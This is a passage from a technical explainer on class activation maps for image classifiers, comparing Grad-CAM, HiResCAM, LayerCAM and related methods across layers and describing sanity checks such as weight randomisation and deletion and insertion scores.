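α_k = average of g_k over all cells

Grad-CAM(cell) = max(0, sum over k of α_k × A_k(cell))

Taking the maximum with zero removes negative values. Without this step, Grad-CAM's error in locating objects on a standard benchmark rose from 59.65 to 74.98 per cent. But the step also hides evidence against the class, so the map from before it is also useful for investigating a particular decision.

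Grad-CAM gives each channel one weight for the whole image. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, drop the averaging and multiply each activation by its own gradient:

HiResCAM(cell) = sum over k of g_k(cell) × A_k(cell)

LayerCAM is nearly the same. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, in *LayerCAM*, set out to produce reliable maps at many layers, from coarse to fine. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) describes their formula as HiResCAM with negative gradients set to zero before the multiplication:

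LayerCAM(cell) = max(0, sum over k of max(0, g_k(cell)) × A_k(cell))

Suppose a layer has one channel and two cells, with activations (3, 1) and gradients (+1, −1). The average gradient is 0, so the Grad-CAM map is blank, although both cells affect the score.

| Method | Weights in the two cells | Map |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0, 0 | (0, 0) |
| Grad-CAM, positive gradients only | 0.5, 0.5 | (1.5, 0.5) |
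| HiResCAM | 1, −1 | (3, −1) |
| LayerCAM | 1, 0 | (3, 0) |

The second row matters because programs labelled "Grad-CAM" can draw different maps. *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (2022) found that some of them keep only the positive gradients when they compute the average. Such a program would give the second cell positive credit here, although raising its activation would lower the score.

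### Why averaging fails early

At the last convolutional layer of a ResNet, averaging the gradients loses no information. The network averages each feature map over its N cells and multiplies the result by a weight w_k, so every cell of channel k has the same gradient, w_k / N. Draelos and Carin prove that CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give identical maps in this case after rescaling. LayerCAM still differs because it drops every channel with a negative weight.

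Early layers lack this uniformity. A filter that responds to vertical edges may respond to a zebra's stripes and also to a fence behind it. More stripes may raise the score for "zebra" while more fence lowers it, so the same channel needs a positive weight in one place and a negative weight in another. *Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations* (Qiu, Jin and Zhang, 2023) gives this as the reason global weights fail in shallow layers, where they can neither filter out the irrelevant parts of a feature map nor bring out the important ones.

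Cancellation is worse on the larger grids of early layers. If the gradients in a channel were independent and had random signs, their average would typically be one seventh the size of a single gradient on a 7 by 7 grid (49 cells), and one fifty-sixth on a 56 by 56 grid (3,136 cells). Real gradients are not fully independent, but after so much cancellation, the channel's weight depends heavily on small imbalances between positive and negative areas.

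Display software rescales each map to its own maximum, so an early-layer Grad-CAM map looks as bright as any other even when nearly everything in it has cancelled out. Comparing the map's highest value before rescaling with typical products of gradient and activation in the same layer reveals the problem.

### Credit for regions the model cannot use

Using a single weight per channel can also assign credit to places that don't affect the classifier's decision. If a channel matters in one corner of the image, Grad-CAM applies the same weight everywhere else the channel is active.

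In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (IJCAI 2025), Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau built a classifier to test for this error. They took a network based on VGG16, whose last convolutional layer has a 14 by 14 grid, and permanently set to zero all the weights applied to the lower nine rows of that grid, so the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows could not affect the output. The network was still a reasonable classifier, with an accuracy of 66.5 per cent on ImageNet, compared with 71.5 per cent for a version without the zeroed weights.

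They then made images with two objects of the same class, one in the visible part and one in the blocked part. To measure how much of each map fell in the blocked part, they divided the length of the vector of the map's values there by the length of the vector of all its values. A uniform map would score 49 out of 100.

| Method | Score in the blocked part (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 |
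| Score-CAM | 19.9 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 |
| EigenCAM | 51.7 |

These figures are for images assembled from ImageNet photographs, and images from a generative model gave similar results. The test is hard because each blocked object activates the same features as the visible one. Most photographs would probably produce less misplaced credit, but a hospital's mark printed twice on a radiograph, or two people in the same uniform, would create the same situation.

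Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM do not use gradients. They compute each channel's weight by running the network with the image masked or the channel switched off. They also fail at early layers, so the failure comes from giving each channel a single weight, not from how that weight is computed.

HiResCAM scored exactly zero because a cell that cannot affect the output has a gradient of zero. Taimeskhanov and colleagues did not test LayerCAM, but its formula gives zero in those cells for the same reason. Both methods do this at every layer. HiResCAM's values also equal each cell's actual contribution to the logit, but only at the last convolutional layer of a network that ends in one fully connected layer. Draelos and Carin state that this is not guaranteed at other layers, where the rest of the network is no longer linear.

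### From the pixels to the last layer

The image itself can serve as a layer, with the three colour channels as its feature maps. Draelos and Carin point out that HiResCAM applied there is gradient times input. The same formula therefore gives a continuous series of maps, from a pixel-level map to the original CAM.

The values in each map of this series also add up to nearly the same total. A network made of convolutions, ReLUs and pooling behaves like a linear function near any one image. If it had no bias terms (the constants that each layer adds), the HiResCAM values at every layer would add up to exactly the class logit. With bias terms, the total at a given layer is the logit minus the contribution of the biases in later layers. Moving from one layer to another therefore mainly redistributes the same total over a different grid. *Rethinking Class Activation Maps for Segmentation* (Dong,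 Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes FullGrad, which adds maps of the bias terms to gradient times input.

In ResNet-18, a small ResNet, computing LayerCAM on the 56 by 56 grid takes five steps.

1. Run the image forwards and store the activations at the end of the first group of residual blocks. This layer has 64 channels, so there are 200,704 numbers.
2. Work backwards from the class logit, as for gradient saliency, but stop at this layer. The gradients form an array of the same shape.
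3. Set the negative gradients to zero. For HiResCAM, leave them as they are.
4. Multiply each activation by its gradient and add up the 64 products in each cell.
5. Draw the result as 56 by 56 plain squares before enlarging it.

Residual networks have shortcuts that carry information around each block, so a map made from a convolution inside a block leaves out whatever the shortcut carries. Taking the activations after the block adds the shortcut to the convolutions' output avoids this.

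### Grid size and native resolution

The table lists a ResNet's grids for a 224 by 224 pixel image. The last column gives the receptive field at the end of each stage of ResNet-18, calculated with the rule for working back from one cell towards the image.

| Grid | Number of cells | Square under one cell, in pixels | Receptive field, in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 × 112 | 12,544 | 2 × 2 | 7 × 7 |
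| 56 × 56 | 3,136 | 4 × 4 | 43 × 43 |
| 28 × 28 | 784 | 8 × 8 | 99 × 99 |
| 14 × 14 | 196 | 16 × 16 | 211 × 211 |
| 7 × 7 | 49 | 32 × 32 | 435 × 435 |

The receptive field is larger than the cell's square in every row, because every filter wider than one cell also covers neighbouring cells, and these margins add up from layer to layer. At the last layer, the field is nearly twice as wide as the image. The square lies near the centre of the field, so it is a sensible first guess for the location of the evidence, but the evidence may lie partly or wholly outside it.

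In the blocked network, the nine blocked rows of cells, out of 14, lie over the lower 144 rows of pixels. Only 54 pixel rows were unable to affect the output, because the receptive fields of the cells still in use extended far down the image. Someone judging by the squares would have expected all 144 to have no influence.

The CAM value at an early-layer cell can depend on the whole image, even if the cell has a small receptive field. The cell's activation depends only on the pixels in that field, but its gradient also depends on which later ReLUs are on, and these respond to the rest of the image. Covering an object elsewhere in the image can therefore change the CAM value without changing the cell's activation.

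Maps are usually enlarged by bilinear interpolation, which hides their grid by blending neighbouring values. A single bright cell in a 7 by 7 map becomes a spot 64 pixels wide at its base, with a definite centre and a gradual edge that were produced by the interpolation, not by the map's calculation. Domeniconi and colleagues add that enlarging a map this much creates artefacts and obscures fine detail. Drawing the map as plain squares at its native resolution shows how many separate measurements it contains and which cells are zero.

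A finer grid helps locate objects. GoogLeNet normally ends in a 7 by 7 grid. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* removed some of its last layers to get a 14 by 14 grid. The error rate for drawing boxes around objects, counting a success if any of five guesses was right, fell from 49.3 to 43.0 per cent, although the network classified slightly worse. The changes also included a new convolutional layer and retraining, so the grid may not account for the whole gain.

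Plain vision transformers don't produce finer maps at early layers than at late ones. ViT-B/16, for example, keeps the same 14 by 14 grid of tokens throughout. Even in the first layer, attention lets each token take in information from the whole image. Some transformers, such as Swin, start with small patches and merge them in later layers, so their early layers do have finer grids.

Many plain transformers compute the class scores from one special token that does not correspond to any position in the image, so the image tokens that leave the final block have no effect on the scores and their gradients are all zero. A class activation map therefore has to use the tokens that enter the final block, or an earlier layer.

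### A hidden layer for the six-pixel classifier

The six-pixel classifier, f = min(1, x1 + x2) + x5 × x6, can be written with a hidden layer. The layer divides the row into three cells, for pixels 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6, and applies two filters to each cell's pixels a and b. The first filter computes min(1, a + b) and the second computes a × b. The score is the first filter's value in the first cell plus the second filter's value in the third cell, which equals f. When every pixel is 1, both filters produce the feature map (1, 1, 1).

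The gradient of the score is (1, 0, 0) for the first feature map and (0, 0, 1) for the second. Multiplying by the activations and adding gives

HiResCAM = LayerCAM = (1, 0, 1)

This map highlights the redundant pair, pixels 1 and 2, which did not show up in the gradient, gradient times input or single-pixel occlusion. The function is flat between the pixels and the hidden layer because min(1, x1 + x2) has reached its maximum. The map's calculation starts at the hidden layer, so it does not include this flat part.

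Grad-CAM does much worse on the same layer. Each channel's average gradient is 1/3, so the map is (0.67, 0.67, 0.67), and the irrelevant middle cell has the same value as the other two. This three-cell example shows the error that Taimeskhanov and colleagues found.

The hidden-layer map has a lower resolution than the input. It shows that something in pixels 1–2 matters, but it would be the same if only pixel 1 mattered. Enlarging it to six pixels by repeating each value gives (1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1), which happens to be right for this classifier. Bilinear interpolation gives (1, 0.75, 0.25, 0.25, 0.75, 1), which assigns a quarter of the maximum to pixels 3 and 4, even though they have no effect.

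A hidden layer doesn't always solve the saturation problem. If the redundant pixels were 1 and 4, they would lie in different cells, so the network would have to combine them after the hidden layer, and the ceiling would come after it too. Both cells would then have a gradient of zero. In general, a map is affected by every flat region between its layer and the logit. A ResNet's last convolutional layer has no flat regions after it, since only averaging and a weighted sum remain, whereas an early layer has almost the whole network after it. An early map therefore shares much of the weakness of gradient saliency.

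### Noise and weak class specificity

When Selvaraju and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to successively earlier layers, it located the object less and less well. They attribute this to the small receptive fields of early layers, which respond only to local features that matter to the next layers. In ResNets, the maps became much less specific to the class when they moved to layers with a different grid size.

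Qiu and colleagues measured a similar decline on 2,000 ImageNet photographs with a version of VGG16. They kept the half of the pixels that scored highest on a map, blurred the rest, and recorded the average percentage drop in the class probability.

| Method | 14 × 14 grid | 28 × 28 grid | 56 × 56 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 44.5 | 72.9 | 83.8 |
| LayerCAM | 24.3 | 27.3 | 30.8 |

LayerCAM declines far less, as expected if cancellation is Grad-CAM's main problem. Every map keeps half of the pixels in this test, so none can score higher by marking the whole image. However, a scattered map leaves sharp fragments surrounded by blur, and this unnatural image may confuse the classifier. Some of the decline may come from this confusion rather than from worse pixel rankings.

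Another experiment gives more direct evidence of cancellation. Dong and colleagues compared Grad-CAM maps with hand-drawn outlines of objects and scored the overlap from 0 to 100. For VGG16, the score was 25.3 at the last stage, 14.0 at the fourth and 10.1 at the first. Summing the maps of all five stages gave 21.6, worse than the last stage alone. When they removed the negative gradients before averaging, the five-stage score rose to 26.9.

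These scores measure how well a map overlaps an object's outline, which is poor evidence of faithfulness. Draelos and Carin tested a ResNet variant in which HiResCAM was provably exact. Grad-CAM still overlapped the objects better (31.8 against HiResCAM's 29.1), because its maps tended to be larger and rounder, covering more of each object.

LayerCAM also has a problem with noise. In a deep network, the gradients in neighbouring cells can become almost unrelated, which researchers call the shattered gradient problem. Draelos and Carin attribute the noisy look of pixel-level maps to this problem, and Qiu and colleagues say it is why LayerCAM performs worse at early layers.

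With such noisy gradients, LayerCAM maps where the features are active, regardless of which class the user asked about. At an early layer, those features are edges and textures. As a rough calculation, suppose a cell has 64 channels, all with an activation of 1, and its gradients are noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. HiResCAM adds positive and negative terms, so its value is typically about 8 in size, with either sign. LayerCAM sets negative gradients to zero, which leaves an average of 0.4 per channel, so its value is about 26. Doubling the activations would double that value. LayerCAM's map can look cleaner than HiResCAM's because it resembles the photograph.

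Computing the map for a second, unrelated class is a quick check for this effect. The activations are the same for both classes, so any difference between the maps must come from the gradients. If the two maps look alike, they mostly show the activations.

It is less clear whether the early layers themselves lack information about the class. *Relevance-CAM* (2021) reports class-specific maps even from shallow layers, using weights from relevance propagation, which passes the score backwards by dividing it among the inputs of each layer. This suggests that using gradients as weights causes part of the problem. *Poly-CAM* (2022) combines maps from several layers, also without gradients, to avoid their noise.

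Qiu and colleagues start from the last layer and work back. Their method, FG-CAM, first computes an ordinary CAM there, channel by channel, and then distributes the importance of each cell over the cells that fed into it, in proportion to their positive contributions:

share of input i = (positive contribution of i / sum of all positive contributions) × importance of the later cell

If a cell has an importance of 6 and its three inputs contributed 2, 1 and −4, the inputs receive 4, 2 and 0. Applied to the first hidden cell of the six-pixel classifier, the rule would give pixels 1 and 2 half a point each, even though their gradients are zero. In the same test on half-blurred photographs, FG-CAM's loss of probability hardly changed, from 18.7 on the 14 by 14 grid to 19.7 on the 56 by 56 grid. However, these maps depend on the sharing rule and no longer measure how the score responds to a change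 in an early cell.

### Which layer scored best

Herdt and colleagues compared maps computed at the input and at the hidden layers of four networks: ResNet-34, ResNet-50, an adversarially trained ResNet-50, and a ResNet-18 that detects tumours in microscope slides. They used the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, and also computed Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer. Six of the eight best scores (one for insertion and one for deletion per network) came from a hidden layer.

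For ResNet-50, DeepLIFT on the 56 by 56 grid had the best deletion score, 0.044 (lower is better), compared with 0.147 for Grad-CAM. DeepLIFT on the 14 by 14 grid had the best insertion score, 0.706 (higher is better), compared with 0.684 for Grad-CAM. ResNet-34 also had its best deletion score on the 56 by 56 grid, but its best insertion score was on the 28 by 28 grid. No layer was best on both tests for either network.

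Several details limit what this comparison shows about early CAMs. Hidden layers had an advantage because there were many to choose from and only one input layer. Two of the six winning maps came from networks in which Herdt and colleagues had replaced the strided layers to remove checkerboard noise. They did not test HiResCAM or LayerCAM, although DeepLIFT, like them, combines activations with their effect on the score. The choice of formula also mattered, since the plain gradient's insertion score in ResNet-50 was only 0.531 even at its best layer, well below Grad-CAM's.

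Unlike the other networks, the adversarially trained network got its best insertion score from integrated gradients at the input. This is consistent with the much cleaner pixel gradients of such networks.

The layer also affects what a map shows. In the tumour detector, maps from earlier layers highlighted the outlines of cell nuclei, while maps from deeper layers highlighted the whole nuclei. A pathologist might mistake these for two different explanations of the decision, when the difference comes from the layer. Comparing maps from two or three layers helps avoid this mistake.

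### Multiplying early maps by deeper ones

RefineCAM, which Domeniconi and colleagues proposed in 2026, uses the deeper layers to clean up an early map. The user chooses any CAM method and computes a map at the chosen layer and at each deeper layer on a list, typically one layer per grid size. RefineCAM enlarges all of these maps to the size of the image and multiplies them pixel by pixel:

RefineCAM(pixel) = map at the chosen layer × map at the next deeper layer × … × map at the last layer

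The method multiplies the maps from the early and later layers, then rescales the product to lie between 0 and 1. Domeniconi and colleagues compare the multiplication to a logical AND, because a pixel keeps a high value only if its value is high in every map. The early map supplies the fine detail, and the later ones suppress edges and textures unrelated to the class.

Suppose an edge on a dog has values of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 in four maps, from early to late, and an equally sharp edge in the background has values of 0.9, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The two edges are equally bright in the earliest map, but multiplying the values across all four maps gives 0.58 for the dog's edge and 0.007 for the background edge.

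Multiplication also exaggerates small differences. A pixel with 0.9 in all four maps gets 0.66, and a pixel with 0.5 in all four gets 0.06, so a ratio of less than 2 becomes more than 10. The geometric mean, which is the fourth root of the product, would undo this without changing the order of the pixels. Domeniconi and colleagues tried it but preferred the plain product, which did better on their own score for most CAM methods. A RefineCAM map's sharp contrast is therefore partly a result of the arithmetic, and a faint area may have had moderate support at every layer.

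Because the method multiplies the maps together, a pixel that is zero in any one of them is zero in the product, however bright it is in the others. Domeniconi and colleagues state this limitation. The last layer's map can be zero even where there is real evidence for the class, because one cell of its 7 by 7 grid covers a large area and may respond to features both for and against the class. If the total is negative, Grad-CAM sets it to zero, and the multiplication then erases or dims the fine detail under that cell. A small watermark in the corner of a radiograph could disappear from the map in this way.

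Any pixel that the early map omits is also missing from the product of the maps. In the six-pixel example, the gradient-times-input map is (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1), and the hidden-layer map enlarged to plain squares is (1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1). Their product is (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1), which omits the redundant pair (the first two pixels) even though the hidden-layer map included it.

RefineCAM raised Domeniconi and colleagues' score for most CAM methods on three convolutional networks but lowered it for four of the five methods on Swin-Tiny. Before relying on a refined map, it is worth looking at its component maps, each at its native resolution. An area that is bright in one of them but missing from the refined map is a good place to run an occlusion test.

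## Testing a single map against the model

If a map would look the same for another class, or for a network that had learned nothing, it can't explain the classifier's decision. So each map needs testing on its own before comparing methods. The quickest test takes one more backward pass, and the slowest can take hundreds of runs of the classifier or even a new round of training, so it makes sense to run them from quickest to slowest.

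### Computing the map for another class

The map should change when it is computed for a different class. *Finding the right XAI method* (2023), a guide for climate scientists, includes this among its checks. For a gradient map or a class activation map, the test takes one extra backward pass, starting from the other class's logit. Occlusion needs no extra runs if the program saves the scores of all classes, which the classifier outputs on every run.

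One can compare an image's maps for two classes by eye or with SSIM, the structural similarity score, as *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) does for satellite images. The two classes should be unrelated. If the maps for "dog" and "teapot" look alike, they mostly show the image or the network's activations, as an early LayerCAM map can. If they differ, they depend on the class, but both may still highlight the wrong evidence.

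Maps for related classes are harder to interpret because the classes can share evidence. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition*, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) trained a small convolutional network to recognise 38 hand signs. For five misclassified photographs, they computed Grad-CAM maps for the true and predicted signs, and both maps fell on the same hand in every case. They conclude that the network used the right region but confused the signs. This is plausible, since some signs differ by the position of one finger and the map's 14 by 14 grid can't separate fingers. But a map that didn't depend on the class would also have fallen on the hand both times. A collage of two photographs with different signs would be a better test, because the map should move from one hand to the other when the target sign changes.

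In a two-class network, the two probabilities add up to 1, so whatever raises one lowers the other by the same amount, and their gradients are exact opposites. Taking absolute values therefore makes the maps for the two classes identical, however good the method is. Keeping the signs avoids this problem.

### Comparing the map with an edge detector

An edge detector is a filter that marks sharp changes in brightness. It uses neither a model nor training data, so its output can't explain a classifier's decision. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, compared edge maps with attribution maps for Inception v3, a convolutional network, and found that some of the attribution maps looked strikingly similar to the edge maps. The closest matches came from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, and its variants.

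They traced the resemblance to convolution, using a network with one filter, a ReLU and a sum. A single row of pixels can show the effect. Suppose the left half of the row has a brightness of 0.9 and the right half 0.1. At each position, the filter adds 1 times the left neighbour, −2 times the pixel and 2 times the right neighbour.

In a uniform area, this sum equals the brightness, so the ReLU lets it through. Every pixel there contributes to three active outputs and has a gradient of 1 − 2 + 2 = 1. At the last bright pixel, the sum is 0.9 − 1.8 + 0.2 = −0.7, and the ReLU blocks it. The three pixels that feed this output each lose one term, so the gradient along the row is

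… 1, 1, 0, 3, −1, 1, 1 …

The map marks the edge even though the filter's weights are arbitrary and the network has learned nothing. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks.

The comparison involves shrinking the edge map to the attribution map's native resolution and computing a rank correlation between the two. A high correlation is a warning but not proof of failure, because the classifier may rely on outlines. The correlation is more worrying if the attribution map also follows the outlines of background objects. A low correlation only rules out edges as the explanation. A blob in the middle of the picture is another useful control, since photographers tend to centre their subject. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) argues that a map should beat the best such trivial control, not just a random map.

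This check matters most for maps from early layers. Ahmed and Syfullah computed Grad-CAM at each of their network's four stages. The first-stage map highlighted every contour, those of the hand no more than the others. The hand began to stand out at the second stage. The third-stage map had separate peaks on the extended fingers, which merged into one region at the fourth stage.

### Randomising the network's weights

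The best-known test replaces learned weights with random numbers and recomputes the map for the same image. If the map hardly changes, it doesn't depend on what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues did this in two ways. In cascading randomisation, they started with the layer nearest the output and worked back until the whole network was random. In independent randomisation, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the others intact. They tested Inception v3 on ImageNet and smaller networks on images of digits and clothing.

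Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when the model's weights were randomized, so Adebayo and colleagues counted both methods as passing. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map, failed because their maps stayed almost the same even after every weight was random.

The results for gradient times input and integrated gradients depended on the measure. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers were randomized, and the rank correlation of the absolute values stayed high. With the signs kept, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The measure also mattered for Grad-CAM. By SSIM on Inception v3, its maps stayed about as similar to the originals as those of guided backpropagation, which failed the test.

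In a version of the test that needs more computation, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them, and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed again. Guided backpropagation still gave positive values to most of a digit, so someone looking only at the map could have taken it for a sensible explanation.

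A map can pass the randomization test and still be badly incomplete. The hidden layer of the six-pixel classifier has two filters in each of three cells. Replacing its output weights with random ones (0.2, −0.9 and 0.5 for the first filter, and 0.4, 0.7 and −0.1 for the second) changes the pixel gradient from (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1) to (0.4, 0.4, 0.7, 0.7, −0.1, −0.1). The gradient map clearly passes because it changes with the weights, but the original map still misses the redundant pair that contributes half of the score.

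### Objections to the randomisation test

The first dispute was about integrated gradients. Adebayo and colleagues had reported in an earlier paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), that randomly initialised networks produced much the same explanations as trained ones. Sundararajan and Taly, who are among the inventors of integrated gradients, replied in *A Note about* (2018) that two choices in the analysis had caused this similarity.

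One choice was to take absolute values. The other was to count pixels that must be zero in both maps. Integrated gradients with a black baseline always gives a black pixel zero, and about 80 per cent of a typical digit image is black. If a share q of the pixels is zero in both maps and the remaining values are unrelated, Spearman's rank correlation is about

3q / (3q + (1 − q)²)

For q = 0.8 this gives 0.98, so two unrelated maps look almost identical. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4. Most of what remained came from the image, since multiplying the same digit by two random vectors gave an average correlation of 0.42. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero even with the black pixels included.

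The later paper by Adebayo and colleagues reports correlations with and without signs, which largely settles the numerical dispute. But the original warning still holds for the many people who look at unsigned maps. The total attribution also shrank towards zero as the digit network became random, but rescaling a map to its own maximum hides this.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raised a more basic problem: noise passes the test. SSIM multiplies a term for average brightness by this term for structure:

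(2 × covariance + C) / (variance of A + variance of B + C)

For maps scaled from 0 to 1, the usual constant C is 0.0009. Two unrelated noise maps with variances of 0.05 have a covariance of zero, so the term is 0.0009/0.1009, or about 0.009. The test would count this as a large change. Plain gradients resemble noise in deep networks, so their good results on this test may come partly from the noise.

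Randomising from the top also leaves the early layers intact for much of the test, so some similarity between the maps before and after randomisation is correct. If the early layers don't respond to a stretch of smooth lake, the random layers above them can't either, and a faithful map should leave the lake dark both times. Binder and colleagues found that even the class scores in ResNet-34 were clearly correlated before and after randomising a layer, because the network's shortcuts carry information around that layer.

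They also compared the randomisation test with an occlusion test that replaced regions with blurred content in the order given by the map. Guided backpropagation, which fails the randomisation test, did substantially better on the occlusion test than the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. They conclude that randomisation shouldn't be the only reason to choose or reject a method. That seems right, though their result doesn't show that guided backpropagation is reliable. A map of contours could be good at finding the regions the classifier needs just because objects have more contours than backgrounds such as lakes.

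The result of the test also depends on the images. ImageNet photographs usually show one centred object, and a map from an untrained network may highlight it because nothing else is there. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) therefore built tasks in which only part of the picture determined the right answer. In one, they paired photographs from two groups of classes, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a ResNet-18 to name the one from the first group. In the espresso example, guided backpropagation marked only the espresso in the trained network but both objects in an untrained one, so it passed, as did the plain gradient. Yona and Greenfeld suspect that the test, done carefully, is too easy to pass to separate good methods from bad ones.

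The cascade is a weaker test for early class activation maps because an early layer's activations don't change until the randomisation reaches that layer. LayerCAM mostly shows those activations when its gradients are noisy, so if its map looks similar after the top layers are randomised, that is a reason to distrust the map. A HiResCAM map should change much more, but the change may be only noise.

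Ahmed and Syfullah report that their Grad-CAM maps became nearly uniform after they randomised the classifier head and the last stage. Grad-CAM computed these maps from the last stage's feature maps, which the randomisation replaced, so a large change was almost inevitable. Randomising only the head would have tested whether the maps depend on the class weights.

Hedström and colleagues (2024) proposed two repairs. One, which *Unifying VXAI* (2025) describes, averages the results over noisy copies of the input so that random detail counts for less. The other measures complexity instead of similarity:

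score = (complexity of random network's map − complexity of trained network's map) / complexity of trained network's map

Complexity here means the entropy of the map's histogram of values. If it rises from 2.0 for the trained network to 2.5 for a fully random one, the score is 0.25. *REPEAT* (2024) explains that a positive score is desirable because a random network should give a more disordered map. It adds that the test takes less computation because it needs only one fully random network. The test no longer rewards a method for producing noise from the trained network, but it doesn't measure whether the map marks the right places.

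It helps to check that the class scores changed, keep the maps' signs, and use a picture with more than one object. If the map still doesn't change, it shouldn't serve as evidence about what the network learned.

### Removing and restoring pixels in the map's order

Deletion and insertion scores test whether the places a map ranks highest affect the output. A curve with 50 steps takes about 50 runs.

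For the six-pixel classifier, the gradient and single-pixel occlusion both give the map (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1). Removing pixels 5 and 6, the only ones marked, still leaves a score of 1 out of 2, so the map is incomplete. This check also works on photographs if one compares the remaining score with that of a completely filled image.

The table gives both scores as areas under the curve, with the classifier's score divided by 2. Both scores use a fill of 0 and are averaged over all ways of breaking ties.

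| Order of the pixels | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gradient or occlusion map: 5 and 6 first | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Complete map: 1, 2, 5 and 6 first | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Best order for deletion: 5, 1, 2 | 0.25 | not applicable |
| Best order for insertion: 1, 5, 6 | not applicable | 0.75 |

The incomplete map beats the random order on both scores, so beating a random order doesn't show that a map has found all the evidence. The orders with the best scores are also incomplete, so neither score can identify all the relevant evidence. The best deletion order can leave out pixel 6 because removing pixel 5 already loses that point, and the best insertion order can leave out pixel 2 because restoring pixel 1 already earns the other point.

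The random order is essential for interpreting results on photographs. Ahmed and Syfullah tested 200 images and got a deletion score of 0.081 for Grad-CAM, compared with 0.211 for random order. The insertion scores were 0.888 for Grad-CAM and 0.605 for random order. Both gaps are wide, so the regions Grad-CAM marked mattered to the network.

Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *AgroVisNet*, ran the same tests on a network that recognises plant diseases from photographs, mostly of leaves. The better of their two maps had an insertion score of 0.932, but random order scored 0.902. The map therefore closed 31 per cent of the gap between random order and a perfect score of 1, compared with 72 per cent for hand signs, where the insertion score was lower, at 0.888.

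On deletion, Mandal and colleagues' maps did worse than random order, scoring 0.356 and 0.340 against 0.225. They explain that a leaf fills most of the frame and has evidence throughout, so removing one compact region leaves plenty behind. They consider insertion more informative for such images. The explanation is plausible, but a map gets only weak support when the more favourable score is chosen after seeing both.

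The control may also be part of the problem, because random deletion scatters small holes over the whole leaf and damages its texture everywhere, while deletion guided by a Grad-CAM map removes one solid area. A fairer control would remove an area of the same shape in a different place, for instance by using the map of another photograph, so that any remaining gap would be due to location.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019) found that removal scores varied widely between images, even though their averages over many images were precise. It also found that removing the most relevant pixels first and removing the least relevant first measure different things. One way to test a single map is to compare its removal score with the scores of 99 random pixel orders on the same image. A map with no information would beat all 99 about once in 100 tests.

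### The problem of unnatural images

As in an occlusion test, the score may fall because the image is damaged rather than because evidence is lost. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) found that deletion scores vary greatly with the fill value. Fills that remove information well also make the image unnatural sooner, so there is no obviously right choice. Insertion scores depend less on the fill, but this is troubling because the starting image is already unnatural, and the score favours whichever map makes it look normal again in the fewest steps.

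One answer is to retrain the network. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which removes the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network on the modified training images, and measures its accuracy on the modified test images. Because the new network was trained on images with missing pixels, the test images resemble its training data. If its accuracy falls, the removed pixels carried information that the rest of the image couldn't replace.

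If the accuracy doesn't fall, the reason is less clear. The removed pixels may have been useless, or other pixels may carry the same information. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* notes that when inputs are fully redundant, the accuracy might not drop until all of them are removed. If every image lost pixel 1 of the six-pixel row, a retrained classifier could use pixel 2. The retrained classifier can also learn from the shape of the gap, since a bird-shaped gap suggests a bird.

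ROAR also requires a lot of computation. It trains five networks for each method and each amount of removal, so testing five amounts takes 25 networks per method. It can't test one map of one decision by an existing network, because it evaluates a method over a whole dataset with new classifiers.

ROAD, short for "remove and debias", avoids retraining by filling the removed pixels with values estimated from their surroundings, plus some noise. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) ranked eight attribution methods with and without retraining, using this fill both times. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.84 when the most relevant pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least relevant were removed first, so retraining added little.

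ROAD can be used on a single map, but like any plausible fill, its fill can put the evidence back. In the six-pixel image every pixel is white, so estimating a missing pixel from its neighbours gives white again, and the classifier's score would hardly change whatever order the pixels were removed in. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that both ROAR and ROAD also favour blurry maps. Blurring a map adds no information about the network, so this bias gives smooth, coarse CAMs an undeserved advantage over pixel gradients.

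### Testing the scores themselves

Since these scores disagree, Domeniconi and colleagues tested the scores. They began with average drop, which multiplies the image by the map and measures how much of the class probability is lost. A map of all ones leaves the image unchanged, so it gets a perfect score.

ADCC tries to prevent this by combining average drop with two other measures. Complexity is the average value of the map, so a map of all ones does badly. Coherency is the correlation between the map and a new map computed from the masked image. ADCC is their harmonic mean, which is low if any one part is low:

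ADCC = 3 / [ 1/coherency + 1/(1 − complexity) + 1/(1 − average drop) ]

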